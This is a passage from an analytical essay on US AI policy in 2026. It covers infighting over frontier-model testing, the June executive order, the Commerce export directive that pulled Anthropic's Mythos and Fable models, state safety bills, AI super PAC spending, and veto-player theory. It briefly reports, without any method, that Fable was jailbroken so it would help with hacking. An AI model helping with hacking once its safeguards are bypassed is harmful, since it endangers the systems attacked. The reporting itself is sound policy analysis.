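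The rest of the government was dealing with Anthropic in different ways. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it, and the two were fighting in court. The White House at one point considered an order to remove all Anthropic products from government systems, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Yet agencies were already testing Mythos, and on 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that the Treasury was among the agencies hoping for access to the model. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he answered "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). On 30 April the administration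 moved to stop Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, the law firm Jones Walker notes.

### The fight over who tests

By early May several drafts of an executive order were circulating. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, and its cyber office was working on a separate scheme for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that its testing body, CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

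Hassett then said on Fox News that future models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the remark and Wiles's response, a rare post on X saying that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett soon told another channel that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. A few days after CAISI published its new agreements, its staff received an unexplained order to take the page down, according to a source in *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026).

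The underlying argument was over whether civilian or intelligence agencies should do the testing. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's Washington Post story, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, quotes an anonymous participant calling it a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. The office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies did the testing, and that other countries would see it as a weapon.

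Cairncross was also at odds with Bessent over the drafting, according to four anonymous sources in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system, and the two men disagreed over their respective "lanes".

Most of what outsiders know about the camps comes from two articles. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relays a Politico story based on two anonymous senior officials, and WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* cites unnamed aides in several agencies.

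| People | What they reportedly wanted | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | No review that could harden into licensing | His public statements on regulation; anonymous accounts of his call to Trump |
| Wiles and Bessent | Companies voluntarily show new models to the government first | Anonymous officials in TechCentral.ie and WIRED |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary, and his under-secretary Emil Michael | Tighter limits on Mythos-type models, to keep them from China | Anonymous officials in TechCentral.ie |
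| Cairncross | Testing under the intelligence director; terms the industry could accept | Unattributed report in The Next Web; anonymous official in TechCentral.ie |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, and CAISI | Keep testing in civilian hands | CAISI's public agreements; unnamed Commerce officials in The Next Web |

The table presents a clearer picture than the evidence supports. People who talk to reporters anonymously about a dispute are usually involved in it. The accounts also conflict. WIRED puts Cairncross in the same group as Wiles and Bessent, while other reports say he quarrelled with Bessent. WIRED also says the Pentagon played a secondary role in drafting the order, which is odd if its leaders were pressing for the toughest limits. On the record, the White House said throughout that the president's team was united.

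### The signing that Trump cancelled

On 20 May the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon for an executive order on AI. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, a technology investor, had phoned the president that morning without telling the officials in charge. Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year but still advised Trump from outside. He reportedly argued that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and would give China the lead. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), he had attended briefings on the order that week and indicated that he wouldn't oppose it.

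Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that, besides Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

An official told Politico that the draft had never gone through the inter-agency process, in which departments normally comment on an order before the president sees it. If so, skipping that process let the drafters avoid an argument with other departments, but it also meant that objections came at the last minute, by telephone.

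### What the order of 2 June says

Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the text was nearly identical to the leaked May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences. The first is that the period of early government access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, which answered the companies' complaint, though some in the industry had asked for 14. The second is that the draft called for consulting the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, while the signed order calls for consulting the commerce secretary, acting through that director. This change added Lutnick to the consultation process but did nothing for companies or security.

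Much of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computers. The part on frontier models gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model is covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no waiting period before a public release. It does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the main developers.

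The Treasury also got control of a new clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, while the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA have only a consulting role. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw no clear reason for this choice except perhaps Bessent's outsized role in the policy, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that most of the government's technical expertise sits in the agencies given the secondary role. The theory explains part of this. Bessent had acted fastest and had the banks' support, and he got a programme. But CISA, the obvious agency to run the clearinghouse, hardly appears in any account of the fight. An agency's formal mission seems to have mattered less than having a secretary whom the president and the chief of staff would listen to.

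The order covers only cyber-security, where several agencies already had staff and a mission. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, on 10 June Amodei called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cyber-security, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. The theory predicts the order's narrower scope, but this is fairly weak evidence for it. Mythos was known to be good at hacking, so a government with no internal rivalries might also have started with cyber-security.

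Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it does not rule out imposing one under other legal authority. Section 5, in standard wording, preserves any authority that the law already grants to a department, and Commerce had such an authority.

### How a hacking risk became an export control

Shortly after the order came out, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House about the safety of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Someone had apparently found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get round the safeguards that stop it from helping with hacking. Amazon's point of contact was Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Officials first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according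 to an unnamed official's account quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

By then the government had few good options. The framework was voluntary, and the 60 days for designing it had barely begun. The Treasury had the contact with Amazon but no direct power over software releases. The Pentagon was already refusing to buy from Anthropic. Commerce, however, controls exports, and on 12 June Lutnick signed a letter barring foreign nationals from both models.

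The government has never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that its most likely basis is a 2018 export-control statute, under which Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic.

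The measure fitted the danger so badly because export law is about foreigners, and so the letter was too. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. That is plausible, given the earlier request to pause, but only the people who wrote the letter know. Either way, it had effects that nobody in the camps had asked for. European officials lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered them days before, and foreign companies could no longer use it to find security holes in their own systems.

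On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Fable returned to the public the next day. According to Lutnick, quoted in Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models. These terms have little to do with nationality, so Commerce had used an export rule to bargain for something closer to safety supervision.

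The episode also changed who was in charge. WIRED had reported in early June that Lutnick played a minimal part in the executive order, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to models. Within days of the letter, he was leading talks on model access on the margins of the G7 summit in France. The order of events suggests that Commerce gained control because the White House suddenly needed to compel a company and only Commerce had a suitable power, rather than by winning the fight first and then choosing its preferred instrument.

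Responsibility has mostly stayed with the Commerce Department. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing sources, that by October Commerce was managing the model reviews and had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other agencies kept some responsibility. Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI coordinator, and a co-chair of the president's new task force suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

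### The argument over de facto licensing

Sacks had warned that voluntary review would become licensing. Many observers think licensing did arrive that month, but through Commerce's existing powers, which did not depend on Trump signing anything.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for this view. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. In August officials finished the voluntary framework but kept it secret. Rinehart, who writes for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also describes an "ad hoc licensing regime".

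Calling this a licensing system is legally wrong, or at least premature. No statute or published rule requires a developer to get approval before release, and the order disclaims any such requirement. Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, defended the loose approach in comments to Curi, saying that fixed rules would soon be out of date. But the companies' behaviour fits the critics' description better. A developer that expects Commerce to send another letter will treat a request as an instruction, without the known criteria, deadline and right of appeal that a real licensing system would normally provide.

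Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this on 26 May. They wrote that without an orderly process, the government would respond to the next dangerous model with whatever it could "cook up in short order". Sacks and the companies had fought hardest over a voluntary window of 30 or 90 days, but the measure that took a model off the market was unrelated to that window.

### Other readings of the same events

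The June directive may have been punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fearmongering" to get rules that suited it, and a federal appeals judge hearing the blacklisting case in May called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach". Anthropic said that the jailbreak was minor and that other companies' models had the same weakness. If so, the jailbreak does not easily explain why only Anthropic received a letter. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three explanations in circulation: the quarrel, the jailbreak, and a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access without permission.

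But the restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later fit this reading poorly, because the administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI. Bessent had also spent two months repairing relations with Anthropic. The quarrel probably made officials less patient with Anthropic and may explain why a refused request led to a legal order, but it doesn't explain why the administration was reviewing models at all. The quarrel was also largely the Pentagon's, and other agencies were courting Anthropic at the same time, as the theory of bureaucratic politics would predict.

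The theory has more trouble explaining the role of Sacks and the company heads in May. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk ran no agency, yet they stopped a measure that the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary both wanted. Allison's version allows for outsiders with access to the president, but a theory that counts anyone who can reach him as a participant doesn't rule out much. On the other hand, they won only a twelve-day delay and a shorter window. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, said that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war" when Trump signed practically the same document. Sacks publicly praised the result, according to the conservative site NewsBusters in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). A late intervention can explain why the order was cancelled, but not why Trump signed a similar one afterward.

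The oldest objection to Allison is that presidents matter more than he allowed. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that the president picks the officials who do the bargaining and decides which of them to hear, so their fights take place within limits he has set. One source told Axios that the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation", and an official told WIRED that settling the infighting mattered only "if it gets Trump to yes". Trump's dislike of regulation very likely explains why every draft was voluntary, but it can't explain both the refusal on 21 May and the signature on 2 June. It is also hard to reconcile with the most coercive measure any American government had taken against an AI model.

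The president seems to have set the outer limits in May, while officials settled most of the details within them: who measured hacking ability, who ran the clearinghouse, and whom the drafters had to consult. It's less clear that he set any limits in June. Krasner's objection is much stronger if Trump asked for the directive, but the case supports Allison's view if he learned of it after Lutnick and Bessent had settled it between them.

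The letter and the emails around it would show whether Commerce proposed an export control or was told to find one, and whether anyone mentioned the Pentagon dispute. Successive drafts of the order, with each department's comments, would show whether the Treasury added its own role in the clearinghouse. If the change from 90 days to 30 first appears in a message from a company, that would support the industry reading. The punishment reading could be fairly tested without secret papers if someone found a similar jailbreak in another company's model and checked whether Commerce sent a similar letter.

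Changes of staff also test this view, because if positions come with the job, a new official should soon take the same positions as the old one. The evidence so far is mixed. Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models in 2025, but officials worried about stifling innovation blocked them. The idea revived in July 2026 after some of those officials had left, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). This suggests that the people mattered at least as much as the posts they held. Emil Michael stayed in the same job, but anonymous officials described him in May as wanting tighter limits on Mythos-type models, while Curi in October listed him among those wary of new regulation. He may consistently want to keep models from China and leave American companies alone, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. Wiles, who had coordinated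 the agencies on AI for eight months, is no longer chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. If the reviews at Commerce continue much as before, that will support the theory, but if they lapse, her personal influence over the departments probably mattered more than the theory allows.

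## The view that industry decides

David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk delayed Trump's executive order in May 2026 with a few phone calls. Others in their industry, who were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections at the time, achieved much less.

On this view, governments act on warnings about AI only as far as the leading AI companies will accept. The view doesn't assume bribery. Companies have at least four ways to influence a government, and these don't always work together. Lobbyists ask officials and legislators for particular changes. Donors pay for advertising that helps friendly candidates or hurts hostile ones. Companies also control most of the information about their own models, so an official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do usually has to ask its developer. Finally, companies have structural power, so a government that fears losing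 their investment may hold back without being asked.

Lobbying and election spending are the only forms of industry influence with public records. OpenAI disclosed about $1.8 million in federal lobbying for 2024 and Anthropic about $0.7 million, both well above their 2023 totals. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, disclosed more than $24 million. Election donations have been much larger than OpenAI's or Anthropic's lobbying. *Leading the Future*, a page from Citation Needed's tracker of technology money, lists $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave to one campaign network on a single day in September 2025.

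### Quiet politics and capture

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Few voters follow these rules, and managers mostly got the ones they wanted. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, gives the main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The managers' advantages were their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, both of which Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, ranks above campaign donations. Mark Smith found something similar for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. According to a summary in American Affairs, Smith examined well over two thousand issues and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side.

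Frontier AI got fairly little public attention in 2024, when hardly any voters had a view on whether developers should hire outside auditors. By 2026 AI was getting much more attention, but most of it was about data centres and jobs. If Culpepper is right, companies should now do badly on data centre policy but still quite well on the details of safety law.

Business winning in this way is usually called regulatory capture, which means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know how little they understand turn for help to the people with the most at stake. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 named agenda-setting, in which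 companies influence which problems officials discuss. The interviews help show how capture might happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

Opponents of regulation make the same argument for their own purposes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies could capture a central AI regulator, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law, could try to do the same. Dean Ball, who wrote it, later advised the Trump White House and then took a job at OpenAI. Almost any outcome can look like capture to someone, since a company that supports a bill can be accused of wanting the rules, and one that opposes a bill that fails can be accused of blocking it. It is more informative to look at which parts of a bill companies objected to and whether those parts survived.

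### California's two bills

In California, the same governor decided on two frontier-AI bills by the same author a year apart, which makes this comparison close to an experiment.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a developer broke these rules and serious harm followed, the state attorney general could have sued for damages.

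OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted many of them, dropping a proposed new regulator and most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then gave the bill tentative support. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

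Newsom also asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of what California should do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended making companies disclose more, protecting whistleblowers, and setting up a system for reporting incidents, but took no position on any bill. One of the three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) found the group's principles surprisingly close to the final version of the vetoed bill.

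Wiener used the study to rewrite another of his bills, SB 53, in July 2025. The new version required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general could fine companies that broke these rules. The main concession, which Wiener announced, was "No liability". The version that Newsom signed in September also had no auditor or shutdown requirements for developers and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

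Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, before the final vote. OpenAI and Meta had fought SB 1047 but did not campaign against SB 53 in the same way, and both spoke fairly well of it after Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups remained critical.

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 supports the industry view better than it supports Newsom's explanation. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also covers only the largest models and uses the same computing threshold. The two bills differ mainly in the duties and liability that companies had opposed.

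Comparing the two bills still doesn't isolate the industry's influence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Biden's order required developers to report to the federal government, but Trump had revoked it by the time Newsom signed SB 53. The study had also made it politically easier for Newsom to sign something. And a governor might dislike liability for untested technology without anyone lobbying him. The two bills show at most that Newsom's decisions matched what the largest companies would tolerate.

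### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to follow a safety protocol and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* describes the campaign that followed. Two trade groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. One of them said it would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, although it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz helps to fund, reportedly planned to spend at least six figures fighting this and other AI bills in the state. Anthropic's Jack Clark also had concerns, including that the bill's definitions were too broad.

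Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments brought most of the text into line with SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. This is the strongest evidence for the influence of lobbying, because legislators had already voted for the stronger text and the governor then weakened it in the direction companies wanted. But the governor also had an obvious practical reason to match California's law, so lobbying may not fully explain the changes.

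Companies split over Illinois's SB 315, which has much the same disclosure rules as the other two laws but also requires outside auditors to check that companies follow their own safety policies. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the American Innovators Network and other trade groups opposed the bill, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, with the audit requirement, on 27 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it. Build American AI, a lobbying group backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, announced its support after the vote.

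At most, these bills show that no frontier-AI bill got past a governor while most of the leading developers were fighting it. That doesn't quite show that developers decide, because what they would accept changed a lot in under two years. In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed outside audits, which SB 53 lacked. It may have changed its mind about the risk, or decided that audits added little extra burden once it had to publish its policies anyway. It may also have seen that some law was coming and preferred to support the bill likely to pass. In that last case, politics was influencing the companies' position as much as the companies were influencing politics.

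### What the election money adds up to

A super PAC is an American campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national framework that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed reports it raised. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards, with substantial backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network on condition that the money not go to elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

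Published totals for this money differ by a factor of more than six, mostly because they count different things. The largest, in White’s *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), includes the cryptocurrency industry's spending as well as AI's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts what donors gave, including gifts to groups that don't have to name their donors. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) count spending on races.

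| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI companies together | White |
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups | Campaign Legal Center |
| $80.8 million | Donations to Leading the Future's committees | Citation Needed |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
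| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |
| $37.6 million | Leading the Future's spending for or against candidates in 50 races | Citation Needed |

Leading the Future spent about $10 million of its $37.6 million on the general election, so Public First's share of the primary spending must have been roughly $23 million. The side that wanted more regulation was therefore not much poorer than the side that wanted less.

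More than 40 per cent of the two networks' primary money went to a single contest, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future had promised in November 2025 to stop him, and it spent $8.2 million against him. Estimates of what Public First spent to help him range from $12 million to about $15 million. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher figure because it includes other super PACs that favour AI safety, and an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026) puts the total for all AI and technology groups at over $29 million.

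Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman who won 39 per cent of the vote. Neither network could claim much from the result. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centres. He had also been the favourite, with $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech he said he wouldn't be taking his cues from either AI company. Nathan Calvin of the pro-regulation group Encode AI told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him.

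### What happened in November

After New York, both networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had by then spent $7.4 million on the general election. About 31 per cent of that went to competitive races, all of it in the race of one Republican senator, Darline Graham of South Carolina. White reports that nearly three-quarters of the general-election money went to competitive races, but that figure includes crypto money, more than $64 million of which went to a single Senate race in Ohio.

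The table lists the notable November contests in which AI groups had spent money. The figures are White's, except the one for South Carolina, which is Stan's. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
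| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Ricketts won |
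| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

A candidate's party predicts the results of these nine contests better than the source of the money does. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and the Republican lost in eight of the nine, regardless of which AI group had funded which candidate. Opposition to data centres may still have mattered. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that this opposition shaped key races. The results are good evidence that a few million dollars couldn't win a race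 for a Republican in a bad year, but weak evidence about AI money in particular, including whether voters punished candidates for taking it.

### Fear, access and safe seats

People who think the money works can reply that winning close races was never its main purpose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto groups spread fairly small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win. This rewards loyalty and makes the groups' success rate look impressive. Leading the Future seems to have done much the same when it spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres, who represents a safe Democratic district in New York. Torres would very probably have won the general election without the money, but it gives him a reason to listen to the network.

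Money can also matter more in a primary, because few people vote in it or know the candidates, and in a safe seat the winner is effectively the next member of Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of all advertising on behalf of one candidate, who won his party's nomination. By July, according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates the network supported had won their primaries and only one had lost. Many were incumbents or favourites, so this record is weak evidence of the network's influence, but a few may owe it their seats.

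Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry would become a target. Any fear this creates is harder to measure, because it would show up in bills that nobody introduces rather than in election results.

The limited evidence suggests that the threat has weakened. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* cites a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought the network was unlikely to attack another candidate as it had attacked Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs, and won his primary for the state senate. Leading the Future also spent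 heavily in the Illinois congressional primaries in March, but two months later the state's House unanimously passed the strictest AI bill in the country. Most of these examples come from people who want regulation, however, and who naturally notice the politicians who weren't frightened. A better test would be whether members of Congress who sponsored AI bills before August 2025 became less likely to do so afterwards, particularly those facing a serious primary challenge.

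Culpepper's theory suggests why the attack on Bores may have harmed the industry. In his account, business has the most influence when the public pays little attention, and an $8 million advertising campaign about an AI bill risks drawing attention to it. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concluded in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was among the biggest donors to MAGA Inc, Trump's super PAC, yet the administration still asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June.

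### Information and investment

The two channels without public accounts probably matter more for frontier risk. Bommasani and Singer's group found "systemic opacity" about key parts of how companies build and test their models. A regulator without this information can't easily tell whether a company's objection to a rule is sound. Even Britain's testing institute relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

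Companies can use their control of information to push for stronger rules as well as weaker ones. Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos, for example, alarmed the Treasury and started the argument over federal testing. Laws such as SB 53 and SB 315 are therefore more important than their modest duties suggest, because they give officials some information that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

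Structural power is the hardest channel to test, because a government afraid of losing investment rarely admits it. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The threat was weaker than it sounded, since the bill would have applied to any large developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Newsom may still have taken it seriously. France and Germany tried to soften the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, when each had a promising domestic AI company.

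*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) treats structural power as mutual dependence between a government and particular firms. Hungary's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while it was courting German carmakers, because its economy depended much more on the carmakers. The US government's treatment of Anthropic fits this account only partly. Investors had just valued the company at $900 billion, and federal agencies were already using its models, but the Commerce Department still forced two of those models off the market in June. Dependence may help explain why the department let them back so soon.

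Culpepper also describes how an industry can stop acting together. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would impose structural reform on the large banks, each bank stopped defending their common interests and argued about its own position. AI companies have been dividing in a similar way since Anthropic first broke with the rest of the industry over SB 1047. By June 2026 OpenAI was supporting mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models and distancing itself from the super PAC that its president had funded. A government facing companies this divided has more freedom to act than the industry view implies. A lasting rule that every leading developer opposed would be a harder test of that view, but no American legislature has yet passed one.

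## The view that legislative institutions decide

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked the rest of the European Union not to impose binding rules on general-purpose AI models. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, and French and German AI companies were lobbying for the same thing. The EU still agreed on binding rules within a month and enacted them the following June.

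Industry influence explains some details of the EU's rules on frontier models but not why they exist. A better explanation may be that the EU had already been considering an AI bill for two years when the warnings came in 2023. Supporters of the rules only had to amend that bill, while their counterparts in Washington and London would have needed a new one. On this view, a warning leads to a law if a suitable bill is already under consideration and few people can block it, and the law lasts if it is also hard to undo.

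### Veto players

In a 1995 article and the book *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis developed the best-known theory of why some governments change their laws more easily than others. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. The United States has at least three: the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Britain usually has one, the governing party in the House of Commons.

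Suppose we could score any frontier-AI law for strictness, from 0 (no law) to 10 (a ban), and each player wanted a law as close as possible to its favourite score. The House's favourite is 8, the Senate's is 6 and the president's is 2. If there is no law yet, the president will accept anything below 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. The House and Senate would also prefer any such law to none, so all three can agree on a law between 0 and 4. A House that understands this will ask for one just under 4.

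Suppose they settle on 3. The president would like to weaken the law to 2, but the House and Senate would block that, and the president would block their attempts to strengthen it. The same is true of any law between 2 and 8, so the players who kept the law mild can also prevent it from being changed.

The effect of a warning depends heavily on whom it persuades. Moving the House from 8 to 9 changes nothing, but moving the president from 2 to 5 lets the House, Senate and president agree on any law up to 7. The Senate makes no difference in this example because its favourite lies between the other two, but a fourth player whose favourite was 0 would have prevented any law.

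Tsebelis concluded that laws are harder to change when there are more veto players and when those players disagree more. In his account, many veto players who disagree widely make large changes impossible, while having only one makes such changes possible but not necessarily likely. He also argued that officials and judges have more freedom when the legislature is divided, because it can't easily overrule them. The Commerce Department's use of an old export law against Anthropic in June 2026 is an example.

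### How frontier models entered the AI Act

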